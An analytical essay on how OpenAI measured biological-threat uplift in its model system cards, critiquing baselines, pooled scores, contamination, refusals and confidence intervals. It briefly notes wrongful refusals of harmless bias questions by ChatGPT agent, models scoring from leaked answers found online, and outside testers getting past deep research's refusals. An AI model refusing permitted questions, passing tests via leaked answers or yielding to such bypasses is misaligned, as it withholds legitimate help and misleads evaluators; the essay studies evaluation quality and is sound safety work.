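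A win rate shows which answer the evaluators preferred, but not whether either one was correct or how much better the preferred one was. The ratings for ease of execution are predictions, since nobody carried out the procedures. The evaluators preferred o1-mini's answers to the experts' on this measure about 80% of the time, even though they found them no easier to understand.

### Why the pooled win rates hide differences between stages

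OpenAI reported each win rate as a single figure for all stages together. If the comparisons divided evenly among the five stages, o1 could have reached 75% for accuracy in very different ways:

| Hypothetical pattern | Ideation | Acquisition | Magnification | Formulation | Release | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong throughout | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Weak on ideation | 15% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 75% |
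| Weak on the last two stages | 95% | 95% | 95% | 45% | 45% | 75% |

In the last pattern, the evaluators would prefer the human expert's answer to o1's more often than not on formulation and release. An attacker who needed help with those stages would gain much less than the pooled figure suggests. The second pattern fits the low ideation scores better, but readers can't confirm it.

The pooled figure also depends on how many comparisons come from each stage. With the second pattern, the figure would rise from 75% to about 86% if only one comparison in twenty concerned ideation. OpenAI does not publish how many comparisons came from each stage. Its overview of the tests describes these questions as "pertaining to execution of wet lab tasks" (practical laboratory work), so ideation may have had little weight or none.

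OpenAI gave no pooled win rates for the release versions because they "consistently refuse on certain stages", and an average would have mixed refusals with real answers. The same reasoning supports giving separate figures for each stage for the research versions, because o1 did well on four stages and poorly on the fifth.

### Six experts with o1 for a week

For the second study, OpenAI gave six biology experts access to o1 for a week while they answered the long-form questions. They could hold extended conversations with it, as a real user would. All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet and said it sped up their searches. Two said it helped significantly by giving them information they would not have found online. The experts also said that o1 sometimes invented facts and got details wrong.

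The clearest sign of uplift is that two of the six experts found new information, because the others might have reached the same answers more slowly without the model. Saving time can also help an attacker, though the 2024 study found no evidence that GPT-4 saved any time. But with only six experts, the result is statistically compatible with anywhere from about 4% to 78% of similar experts finding new information.

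The published results of this study don't compare experts' performance with and without a model's help, although OpenAI's overview presents the study as a test of that difference. OpenAI reports what the experts said in a survey, but gives no scores for their answers and describes no group working without o1. It also doesn't specify which version of o1 the experts used. Unless the card notes otherwise, "o1" means the version with safety training, which refused on some stages.

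An earlier round with o1-preview, which also involved six experts, produced almost the same survey results. OpenAI specified that this round used the version without safety training. The experts found that o1-preview often invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions. In January 2025, OpenAI repeated the exercise with o3-mini and seven experts. All of them found it significantly useful, and four said it sped up their searches and gave them information they would not have found online. One said it was mainly a "starting point" for research.

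OpenAI repeated the comparison of answers for o3-mini and reported that the model beat both o1 and the human experts on all three measures. A month later, OpenAI listed neither study among its tests for deep research and reported only the autograder's scores on these questions.

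## Testing troubleshooting and tacit knowledge

A model can answer the long-form questions well and still be of little use to a novice whose experiment has failed. OpenAI relied on this difference in the o1 card, which concluded that the model did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". The long-form questions cannot support that claim, since o1 did well on four of the five stages. Any support has to come from tests of practical problem-solving, and the o1 card contains several.

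Some laboratory skills are manual, such as measuring very small volumes accurately, and a model that only produces text cannot do this. Laboratory work also takes judgement, such as working out why a procedure failed and what to change before trying again. Experienced scientists can often explain this to a colleague, so a model might be able to explain it too. OpenAI's tests concern this kind of judgement. In September 2024, the company said it was developing full laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a United States government research centre, and using written tests as an early indicator in the meantime.

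People disagree about how much tacit knowledge such tests can cover. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) call physical know-how "somatic" tacit knowledge and point out that multiple-choice tests generally miss it. They also suspect that sceptics overstate its importance, because expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They think settling the question would probably take trials in a real laboratory.

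| Test | Questions | Format | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | Short written answers | Median 42%; consensus 57%, later 54% |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 | Short written answers | Average 38.4% |
| SecureBio virology questions | 350 | Multiple choice, with images | Average 40% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge set | Not published | Multiple choice | Median 57%; 80th percentile 63%; consensus 80% |
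| Tacit knowledge brainstorm | 50 | Open-ended written answers | None |
| Computer tasks | Three tasks | Actions on a computer | None |

Four of these tests compare the models with a human baseline, and the results vary a good deal. Deep research scored above the human average on the virology test and BioLP-Bench but well below the median expert on ProtocolQA.

| Test | o1 | Deep research | o3 and o4-mini | ChatGPT agent |
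|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Below 42% | 28% and 27% | 43% for one version of o3, the rest below 42% | Below 42% |
| BioLP-Bench | 33–34% | Above 38.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| SecureBio virology questions | 59% | 55% and 62% | Above 40% | Above 40% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge set | Between 57% and 80% | 68% and 72% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |

### ProtocolQA with and without answer options

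FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, made ProtocolQA from commonly used published protocols. Each question contains a protocol with a deliberate, serious mistake and a description of the faulty result. The model has to work out how to fix the procedure. The original questions were multiple choice. For the o1 card, OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require a short written answer, which it considered harder and more realistic. It also gave this version to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience.

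Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed how the models compared with experts. On the multiple-choice version, which OpenAI used in September 2024, the final o1-preview scored 81% and experts who could search the internet scored about 79%. On the open-ended version, o1-preview and o1 had similar scores, both below the median expert's 42%.

The experts also found the open-ended version harder, although different people took the two versions. In the multiple-choice version, guessing among the five options scores 20% on average, and someone who could not think of the right fix may still recognise it in the list. A novice in a laboratory has no list, so the open-ended version better reflects the help an attacker would need.

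Safety training did not noticeably lower the scores, presumably because a model is unlikely to refuse questions about ordinary published protocols. The release version of o1 beat GPT-4o by 8 percentage points, and the research version beat it by 6.

Deep research had the highest scores in its own card, 28% with web browsing and 27% without. On a different test in that card, it correctly answered 90% of 1,520 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biological knowledge. A model can therefore score well on biological knowledge and still fail to repair most of these protocols.

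### How precise a score of 28% is

A score of 28% on 108 questions means about 30 correct answers. If the 108 questions are a random sample of all the problems of this kind that OpenAI could have asked, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 108) ≈ 0.085

On a different set of questions, deep research could plausibly have scored anywhere from 19.5% to 36.5%. Even the top of that range is below the median expert's 42%, so an unlucky choice of questions probably does not explain the gap. The 42% is also uncertain, because a different group of 19 scientists might have had a different median. Readers cannot calculate how uncertain it is, because OpenAI does not publish the spread of the experts' scores.

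OpenAI's confidence intervals leave out this source of error, which matters even more for comparisons between models. The release version of o1 beat GPT-4o by 8 percentage points, or about nine questions. If both models scored around 20%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points. The margin would be somewhat smaller if the two models tended to fail the same questions, but o1's lead could still be due to chance.

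A model scored above the median expert only once, in April 2025, when a version of o3 without safety refusals scored 43% with web access. The median was 42%, a difference of about one question, and the margin of error at 43% is more than 9 points. Three months later, in the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI lowered the o3 result after further efforts to remove the effect of leaked answers. The lowered o3 score and ChatGPT agent's score, which was then the highest, were both below the median.

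The consensus baseline also changed, from 57% in the o1 card to 54% in the deep research card, a difference of about three questions. OpenAI describes the same group of 19 scientists in both cards and does not explain the change. The change did not affect the verdicts, because no model came close to either figure. But if a baseline can move by three points without explanation, a one-point lead over it is weak evidence that a model outperforms the scientists.

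### Why BioLP-Bench gives a different picture

BioLP-Bench (Ivanov, 2024) also consists of laboratory protocols with mistakes in them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers tests of the language model CWM, describes the task as finding mistakes that would make an experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes. Another language model grades the written answers.

In December 2024, o1-preview scored 36% on this test and o1 scored 33–34%. Both were 13 to 16 points above GPT-4o, and OpenAI described them as slightly below the published expert average of 38.4%. By February 2025, o3-mini and every later model OpenAI had tested scored above that average.

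The test's creator has pointed out that BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA give very different impressions of the same models. On the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet look about equally good, with scores of 53% and 48%. On BioLP-Bench, GPT-4o scored 17%, more than twice Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7.1%. He concluded that the tests might not measure what people think they do, and said nobody knew what caused the difference.

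Another commentator replied that BioLP-Bench might be about twice as hard as ProtocolQA. The commentator noted that o1-preview was close to the experts on both tests, scoring 81% to their 79% on ProtocolQA and 36% to their 38% on BioLP-Bench, and said that matching them on only one test would be more inconsistent. A few months later, deep research showed that kind of inconsistency when it beat the experts on BioLP-Bench but scored 14 points below the median expert on ProtocolQA.

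The two troubleshooting tests can also rank the models differently. On BioLP-Bench, the version of deep research with neither safety training nor web access had one of the two best scores. On ProtocolQA Open-Ended, both release versions beat it. These differences may be small enough to be due to chance.

The disagreement probably comes partly from the human baselines. BioLP-Bench used graduate students because more senior scientists were too expensive, whereas the 19 scientists in OpenAI's baseline all had doctorates. If those scientists had also taken BioLP-Bench, the baseline might have been well above 38.4%, and deep research might have scored below it.

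The baselines cannot explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were so close on ProtocolQA and so far apart on BioLP-Bench. Chance might explain part of it, because a gap of 5 points on roughly 100 questions is well within the margin of error, and GPT-4o's true lead on ProtocolQA could be much larger. The tests also require at least two different troubleshooting abilities, so a score on one is a poor guide to the score on the other. In ProtocolQA, the model is told what went wrong and has to work out the cause. BioLP-Bench is closer to proofreading, and a model that flags harmless changes as errors will do badly even if its scientific knowledge is good. A novice could use help with proofreading a protocol before an experiment and with finding the cause after one has failed.

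That matters for OpenAI's later cards because OpenAI had stopped listing BioLP-Bench by April 2025. There were reasons to prefer ProtocolQA. OpenAI had called it "more diverse and verified", and the 800 BioLP-Bench questions come from only 11 protocols, so many of them overlap. But dropping BioLP-Bench left ProtocolQA as the card's only written-answer test of troubleshooting, and nearly all the models still scored below experts on it.

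Scores from different organisations may not be comparable either. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 25% on BioLP-Bench, and three models from other developers scored between 12.5% and 17.7%. OpenAI's older o3-mini scored above 38.4% in OpenAI's testing. The newer model may be worse at this task than o3-mini, or the two organisations may have used different prompts or graders that differed in strictness.

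Both tests also share the weakness that their mistakes were planted. Ho and Berg doubt that the planted errors in ProtocolQA resemble the ones people make in practice, and they note that an attacker could look up the correct published protocol. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a novice who follows a correct protocol badly can still get a wrong result with no obvious cause, much as in a ProtocolQA question. *K-Bench* (2026) describes an alternative to planted errors. Benchling, a laboratory software company, built the benchmark from changes that scientists had actually made to published protocols.

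### The virology questions

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave OpenAI 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question combines text and images, and the model chooses one answer from several. SecureBio had kept the questions off the internet, so a model could find useful background online but not the answers.

The release version of o1 scored 59%, 18 points higher than GPT-4o. Deep research with web access scored 55% in its release version and 62% in its research version. In April 2025, OpenAI gave the average human score as 40% and reported that every model it had tested, including GPT-4o, scored higher. But GPT-4o's lead was only about one point, which is within the margin of error of about 5 points on 350 questions.

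The same margin makes it hard to see any progress after o1. The scores of 55%, 59% and 62% could all come from equally capable models, and in July 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. SecureBio also saw no improvement over o3 when it tested ChatGPT agent on a small sample from its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The agent answered the ten questions that o3 could already answer and failed the 15 that o3 usually got wrong. Models did not clearly improve at virology troubleshooting over these seven months, even though OpenAI came to treat the newest one as High.

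The human average of 40% is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not say who these people were or how much time they had. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities on the published VCT, even with internet access. Images do not seem to be why they find the test hard, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an expert score of 21.1% on the questions without images.

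Guessing could account for much of the difference between 22% and 40%. Suppose each of OpenAI's questions had four options and a person knew the answer to 20% of them and guessed the rest:

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.25) = 0.40

This person would score 40% while knowing only one answer in five. On the same assumption, o1's 59% would correspond to knowing about 45% of the answers. Its raw score was about one and a half times the average person's, but after allowing for guesses, it would have known more than twice as many answers. The real number of options may be different, but a multiple-choice score can make the gap between a model and a person look smaller than it is.

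Even a large lead over virologists on VCT is only limited evidence of uplift. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about biological risk than ProtocolQA because it targets tacit knowledge that matters for working with viruses, but they are still wary of inferring uplift from questions in this format. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which compares models on eight tests, reports that the best models, without any tools, beat the expert baseline on the text part of VCT. It adds that most such benchmarks still measure knowledge rather than the ability to carry out tasks.

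### How the choice of expert decides the result

Gryphon Scientific, which had helped write the long-form questions, also worked with OpenAI on a multiple-choice set about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The questions span all five stages and focus on points where a lack of tacit knowledge would be an obstacle. An outsider could answer the tacit knowledge questions only through contacts in the field. OpenAI says that only people who have tried the protocol know the answers to the troubleshooting questions.

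The o1 models beat the median expert, who scored 57%, but not the expert consensus of 80%. In February 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 68% and 72% for deep research. It listed them in the order "with and without browsing" but also reported that browsing added 4 points, so the 72% is presumably the score with browsing. By then, OpenAI had replaced the median expert score with the 80th percentile, a score that four out of five experts do not exceed.

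| Expert baseline | Score | Deep research's result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 57% | 11 to 15 points above |
| 80th percentile | 63% | 5 to 9 points above |
| Consensus | 80% | 8 to 12 points below |

Deep research therefore did better than at least four in five experts but worse than the experts' consensus. A consensus usually scores higher than the individuals in it because people who don't know an answer tend to make different mistakes, which a vote cancels out. OpenAI does not explain how it formed the consensus or how many experts took part.

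The relevant comparison depends on what help a novice would otherwise have. Few novices planning an attack could consult even one specialist, let alone a panel. A model that outscores most individual experts could therefore give them expert help they lack, and for them the 80th percentile is already a demanding standard. The consensus is a better test of whether they could rely on the model's advice without checking it. A novice might lose months if the model were wrong on more than a quarter of these points. Neither baseline measures uplift directly, because the cards include no scores for novices using only the internet.

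The consensus score may also be close to the highest that anyone could reasonably get. The consensus disagrees with the official answers on one question in five. The experts are presumably wrong on some of those questions, but on others the official answer might be wrong or open to dispute, and a model that gave the better answer would lose marks.

Among later models, ChatGPT agent and all versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 63%, the 80th percentile score, but no higher than 80%. Web access added 7 points to the score of the release version of o3 and none to o4-mini's. The smaller o3-mini fell short of the 80th percentile score, although the older GPT-4o had scored 66.7% in September 2024. If the questions had not changed in between, scores may depend more on knowing many obscure facts than on reasoning skill.

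A model could therefore pass the 80th percentile without OpenAI considering it dangerous. On the same assumption, GPT-4o did so, and OpenAI had rated it Low. OpenAI also publishes only one score for all five stages, so a weak stage can go unnoticed, as it can with the pooled win rates.

### Problems from scientists' own careers

The remaining written test in the o1 card, which OpenAI calls the tacit knowledge brainstorm, has 50 open-ended questions and no planted errors. Gryphon found expert virologists and molecular biologists who described problems they had run into during their careers and how they had solved them. OpenAI turned these accounts into the questions, concentrating on solutions that are not widely known or available elsewhere.

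All the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points, and they were slightly better than o1-preview. On 50 questions, 11 points is five or six more correct answers. The models improved, but OpenAI gives no human baseline for judging whether they had become as useful as an experienced colleague.

OpenAI treated the test as "contextual", or background to the main results, because it compares each open-ended answer with a single ideal one. A failed experiment can often be rescued in more than one way, so a workable remedy that differs from the ideal answer could get no credit. Two months later, in the deep research card, OpenAI mentioned running tacit knowledge questions in biology as a contextual test but did not publish the results.

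Of the written tests, these 50 questions are arguably the closest to testing the hands-on laboratory skills that the o1 card says models cannot replace. They come from real laboratory work, and a novice could not easily find the answers. For the same reasons, they are expensive to write and difficult to grade, which may be why OpenAI relied more on multiple choice.

### Tasks on a computer

For the o1 card, OpenAI also tested whether models could do some of a laboratory assistant's work themselves. The models had access to a computer and attempted three tasks: using a biological software tool, retrieving a file from a public database and placing an order with a supplier. In one set-up, provided by the software-testing company Ranger, the models worked through a web browser.

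OpenAI tried 12 combinations of model and set-up on each task, and 26 of the 36 results were zero. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate this kind of work. A version of GPT-4o with extra training often went off course, while GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview could correct themselves and solve problems along the way.

The published numbers contain an error. OpenAI describes them as success rates over 10 attempts, which can only be multiples of 10%, yet o1 scored 83% on the database task with one set-up and 17% with Ranger's. Those scores fit five successes and one success in six attempts, or ten and two in twelve. Some attempts may have crashed and been left out of the count, but OpenAI does not mention this. The column headings also use a term that normally means the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which would be either 0% or 100% for a single task tried ten times.

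With so few attempts, a score of zero is also weak evidence of inability. A model that would succeed a quarter of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row:

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

With only six attempts, the chance rises to about 18%.

These results suggest that the set-up mattered at least as much as the model's knowledge of biology. On the database task, o1's score fell from 83% to 17% when the set-up changed. The release version of o1-preview always succeeded on that task, but the research version never did, though it should have been at least as capable. On the ordering task, o1-mini always succeeded with Ranger's browser and the larger o1 always failed. OpenAI said it was developing a harder and broader set of biological computer tasks, but it included none of them in the deep research card or the card for o3 and o4-mini.

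## Choosing the test conditions: refusals, browsing and leaked answers

Scores on OpenAI's written tests, like those on its computer tasks, depend partly on how the company runs the tests. It has to decide whether to test a version that refuses dangerous questions, whether to let the model search the web, how many attempts to count and which snapshot of an unfinished model to use. Each choice can change a score even when the model's knowledge stays the same.

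### Refusals

The post-mitigation version of deep research, which had extra safety training, scored 0% across the physical success stages because it refused the questions. Its score therefore shows how well the training worked on undisguised questions, and only the scores of the version without that training measure capability. OpenAI also reports that outside testers got past some of deep research's refusals on other forbidden topics, so a determined user might still get some answers about biological threats.

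Blanket refusal is easy to recognise, because scores collapse on dangerous questions and hold up on harmless ones. The release versions of deep research had the best scores on ProtocolQA, where there was little to refuse. Occasional refusal is harder to spot. If a model knows 60% of the answers but declines half the questions at random, its score is:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

A stronger model that refuses some questions can get the same score as a weaker model that never refuses and knows 30% of the answers. To tell them apart, someone has to read the answers and count the refusals. Refusals can also lower scores on harmless tests. In a test of social bias, OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent lost marks on clear-cut questions largely because it wrongly declined to answer them.

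OpenAI trains helpful-only models differently from released models in the last phase of development, so the two may differ in how well they follow instructions or use tools, as well as in what they refuse. On deep research's hacking and software tests, OpenAI also adjusted the settings and tools for the pre-mitigation version without browsing but not for the other versions, so a gap between that version and another may come from those adjustments. It makes sense to test both the helpful-only and released models and give most weight to the higher score.

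Refusals can also come from filters outside the model. When SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the filters for biological content were switched off for the whole assessment. With the filters on, a model might have scored low because they blocked answers it was able to give.

### How many attempts count

In the o1 card, OpenAI scored the multiple-choice tests of virology and tacit knowledge with consensus@32. The model answers each question 32 times, and only its most common answer counts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the same measure for the multiple-choice biology questions in the o3 and o4-mini card.

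Suppose a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. It would average 40% on single attempts, but the right option would usually win a vote across 32 attempts. On a question where the model leans towards a wrong option, voting lowers its score by removing its occasional correct answers. The human experts presumably answered each question only once, so their scores are not quite comparable with the models'.

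In the deep research card's hacking tests, the score depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. With browsing, the release version solved 91% of the university-level tasks when one success in 12 attempts was enough, but its average success rate on a single attempt was 56.8%.

### Research or looking up the answers

Web access makes a model more useful to an attacker, so a test without it could understate the danger. But a model with web access may also find the test's answers online, and its score would then overstate how much it could help with a real attack, which has no answer key. OpenAI calls this inflation of scores "contamination". Developers used to guard against it mainly by keeping test questions out of the training data. When a model can search the web during the test, the answers must also be kept off the public internet.

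OpenAI separates contamination from useful research by what the model found. Background information counts as useful research, and the deep research model could find nothing else for SecureBio's virology questions because they are unpublished. The Gryphon tacit knowledge set is also unpublished.

| Test | Published before? | Deep research's gain from browsing |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio virology questions | No | Some, but OpenAI gives no figure |
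| Gryphon tacit knowledge set | No | 4 points |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Yes, as multiple choice | 1 point |
| BioLP-Bench | Yes | 2 points |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | Yes | 3 points |

OpenAI does not classify the long-form questions in this way. Because browsing raised scores only slightly on the published tests, it infers that the model was not finding hints or solutions online. This is reasonable, but the comparison cannot detect answers that a model learned in training, because those would raise its score equally with and without browsing.

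Research is also harder to distinguish from looking up answers than OpenAI's definition suggests. A model might repair a faulty ProtocolQA procedure by finding the original protocol online. This would not show that the model can troubleshoot, but a novice could still get the corrected procedure from it. Whether this counts as contamination depends on whether the test is meant to measure the model's reasoning or its usefulness.

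Browsing can also lower a score when the answer key is wrong. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI found cases where ChatGPT agent's more thorough research exposed possible flaws in the grading rubric that o3 had not run into. The unpublished rubrics for the long-form questions could have similar flaws.

### The one clear measurement

OpenAI measured the effect of contamination directly in cybersecurity. It tested deep research on more than 100 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. People often publish their solutions to these challenges online. OpenAI looked for attempts in which the model had come across hints or solutions online, then recalculated the success rates without those attempts. It did not count an attempt as contaminated if the model had looked for a solution but found one for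 a different challenge.

| Level of challenge | All attempts with browsing | After removing contaminated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

Contaminated attempts accounted for nearly a third of the collegiate success rate and two-fifths of the professional one. After OpenAI removed them, the results with and without browsing differed by no more than the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing had raised the scores mainly through leaked answers and might not have made the model meaningfully better at hacking.

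The filtered figures are not exact either. Removing the attempts in which the model searched for solutions could make the success rate too high, because the model may have searched mostly when it was stuck, which would leave the easier attempts. It could also make the rate too low by removing challenges that the model could have solved alone. The agreement with the results without browsing is better evidence for OpenAI's conclusion.

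These figures can't be applied to biology, because a capture-the-flag challenge has a single short answer that a model can copy from a web page, whereas a long-form biological answer has to satisfy a detailed rubric. Still, the analysis shows that leaks can meaningfully affect scores and that evaluators can find them by reviewing what the model did. OpenAI said it would block sites that contain test answers, build classifiers to measure the effect of leaks and write new tests that have never been online.

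### The corrected o3 result

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* warns that some risk of contamination remained in the ProtocolQA results, including o3's 43%, because online discussions of the benchmark might help a model even if it could not retrieve the answers directly.

When OpenAI lowered that score in the ChatGPT agent card, it cited "further decontamination efforts", which it did not explain, and showed the new score only in a chart. It may have blocked more websites and rerun the test, or removed suspect attempts from the original run.

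The correction also moved ChatGPT agent into first place. Its score in the July chart was the highest but below 42%, so it would have come second to o3's original 43%. The ranking matters because OpenAI cited an improvement over its earlier models when it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High. OpenAI does not say whether it checked the agent's attempts for leaks in the same way. If it checked only o3's, the agent's lead might be partly due to that difference.

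### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI released o1 with its system card on 5 December 2024. Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than the older o1-preview on several of OpenAI's tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint (a snapshot of the model saved during development) that was worse at following instructions. He wrote that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

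The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argued that this made matters worse, because the tests were meant to find out whether the released model was dangerous, and OpenAI was now saying that the released model was more capable than the one it had tested. He asked the company on 11 December which results applied to the final o1 and had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December.

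On 19 December, OpenAI added a section to the card confirming that it had run the preparedness tests on a "near-final" checkpoint and most of the ordinary safety tests on the version released on 5 December. OpenAI wrote that the later changes were incremental improvements in following instructions and formatting, that the underlying base model was the same, and that the earlier results still applied. The card does not cover a further improved o1 that OpenAI launched on 17 December.

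OpenAI's own results make this reply less reassuring. The tested o1 solved 13% of the collegiate hacking challenges and o1-preview solved 25%, a gap OpenAI attributed largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. If instruction-following can account for most of a 12-point gap, improving it could have raised the released model's score considerably. The written biology tests probably depend on it less, since o1 and o1-preview had similar scores on both ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. The Medium rating for biology may well have been right, but OpenAI published no repeat tests of the released model that would settle the question.

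Testing checkpoints instead of final models remained controversial. The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*, drawing on an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, quotes a former technical employee who considered it bad practice. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. For o3 and o4-mini, it ran a last round of automated tests on the versions it was about to release. But those versions refused the planning steps in the long-form questions, so OpenAI still had to measure their knowledge with a related helpful-only model.

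A model can even change during a test. While SecureBio was assessing ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3 on parts of two biology tests. SecureBio's staff, who were entering the questions by hand, noticed the change, but in an automated run the only sign might have been a low score.

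### What the confidence intervals leave out

OpenAI calculates its 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap method. For each question, a computer draws at random from the model's attempts, sometimes picking the same attempt more than once, and then averages the results across all the questions. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. Because the questions stay the same throughout, the interval can leave out much of the uncertainty.

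Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model has a 10% chance of passing each of the first 50 and a 50% chance of passing each of the others, so its expected score is 30%. With four attempts at each question, the margin of error from the attempts is about 4 points:

1.96 × √(0.17 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.040

The 0.17 is the average variance of a single attempt, and 400 is the total number of attempts. A different set of 100 questions might contain more hard ones or fewer, which adds a second source of error:

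1.96 × √(0.04 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.039

The 0.04 is the variance in difficulty between questions. Together, the two sources of variation give a margin of about 5.6 points, but the reported bootstrap margin covers only the first source, which gives 4 points. If OpenAI made 100 attempts at each question, the reported margin would shrink to 0.8 points, while the full margin would still be about 4.

The bootstrap is also less reliable for questions that a model rarely passes. A model with a 10% chance of success will fail all four attempts about two times in three. The bootstrap then has only failures to resample, so it treats the question as impossible. OpenAI acknowledges that this can make its intervals too narrow. The intervals also don't account for refusals, leaked answers or an outdated checkpoint, because those errors affect every attempt in the same direction.

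### Why OpenAI calls the results lower bounds

OpenAI treats its results as lower bounds because better testing might bring out more ability. In the o1 card, it adds that people who use a model for weeks or months may get more from it than participants in a short study.

METR, a research nonprofit, tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 on multi-step computer tasks and estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly. Written biology questions need fewer tools, so the shortfall in scores from such failures may be smaller.

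Specialised training is another gap. The Future of Life Institute found that for the o3 and o4-mini card, OpenAI had tested a helpful-only model, which is willing to answer, but had not reported training one specifically for the subject of a test. Extra training in biology might improve the model's answers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done this kind of customised testing only on older, less capable models.

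Some scores are not strictly a "lower bound", though, because leaked answers can raise a result above the model's real ability, as OpenAI evidently concluded about o3's 43%. The label fits best when the questions have never been online and the model does not refuse.

thezvi objects that a lower bound is the wrong kind of evidence for a decision to release a model, which requires an upper bound on the danger. No set of tests can supply a strict one, because someone may always find a better way to use the model. OpenAI's answer in the o1 card was to release models step by step and monitor how people use them, but monitoring can reveal an underestimate only after the model is already in use.

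## Inferring the whole pathway from its stages

Even a perfectly measured score describes only one stage, while the High threshold concerns a novice who completes the whole process. To relate stage scores to that threshold, evaluators need a way to combine them, and the simplest is to multiply them.

Suppose a project has five independent stages, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at another, and a person has an 80% chance of passing each. The chance of passing all five is:

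0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Now suppose the person has a 90% chance at four of the stages and only 20% at the other:

0.9⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

The average across the stages has fallen only from 80% to 76%, but the chance of finishing has fallen by more than half, to 13%. A model that doubled the person's chance at the weak stage, from 20% to 40%, would double the chance of finishing, while one that made success certain at one of the easier stages would raise it only to about 15%.

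Retries can matter even more. If the person gets three independent tries at each 80% stage and always notices a failure, the chance of finishing becomes:

(1 − 0.2³)⁵ ≈ 0.96

If the person notices only half of the failures and otherwise carries on with a bad result, the chance of finishing drops from 96% to about 55%. With a single try at each stage, raising every success rate from 80% to 90% gives only a 59% chance. Noticing failures can therefore help more than avoiding them, which is one reason to test troubleshooting as well as knowledge, although real retries take time and materials.

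### Why the cards' scores do not fit this sum

The numbers in these examples are probabilities that a person completes a stage, but the long-form scores measure how well a model's written answers satisfy a rubric, and nobody carried the answers out. Multiplying the one figure that OpenAI gives in its later cards, the 20% minimum, across five stages would produce a chance of about 1 in 3,000 (0.2⁵). This low result would be meaningless, because 20% is only a minimum and a user can ask again.

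The stages are not independent either. A careful and patient person will probably do better than average at all of them. In the extreme case, where the same 80% of people pass every stage, the chance of finishing is 80%, not 33%. Dependence can also lower the chance of finishing, since a poor choice during planning can make a later stage harder. The cards contain no information for estimating these effects.

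A person working with a model also has abilities that the model lacks. Luca Righetti, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed this out in an October 2024 analysis of OpenAI's tests. By his reading of OpenAI's charts, GPT-4o alone scored about 0% on the long-form questions, far below the novices who used it in OpenAI's trial. He allows that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading between the two tests.

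People using a model can also fail to get the correct answers it is able to produce. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices using language models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models scored 55–61% without a human. Part of that gap may come from comparing newer models with older ones. Still, a novice using a model can do better or worse than the model does alone.

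### Ruling a danger out

Evaluators can sometimes avoid having to add up the results from every stage. If every stage is necessary, they only need to show that the model clearly cannot give one indispensable kind of help. A test that shows this is called a rule-out test. Righetti says the test must be clearly easier than the task people fear, and the model must clearly fail it.

A model that fails a hard test may still be able to help someone with less skill, so the failure proves little about whether the model is safe. Passing an easy test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it removes the reassurance that failing would have given.

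Righetti applied these conditions to three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI had offered as early evidence about o1-preview's usefulness in laboratory work. None of them clearly met both conditions.

| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Plausibly | No, it matched experts who could search the internet |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge set | Unclear, with no published examples | Unclear: it scored 69%, with no expert score for comparison |
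| Cloning Scenarios | No | Unclear: it scored 39.4%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing |

Righetti suspected that 69% on the tacit knowledge set might already be an expert's score, because difficult multiple-choice tests often contain disputed answers. The baselines that OpenAI published later support him. If the questions had not changed, 69% was above the 80th percentile of experts.

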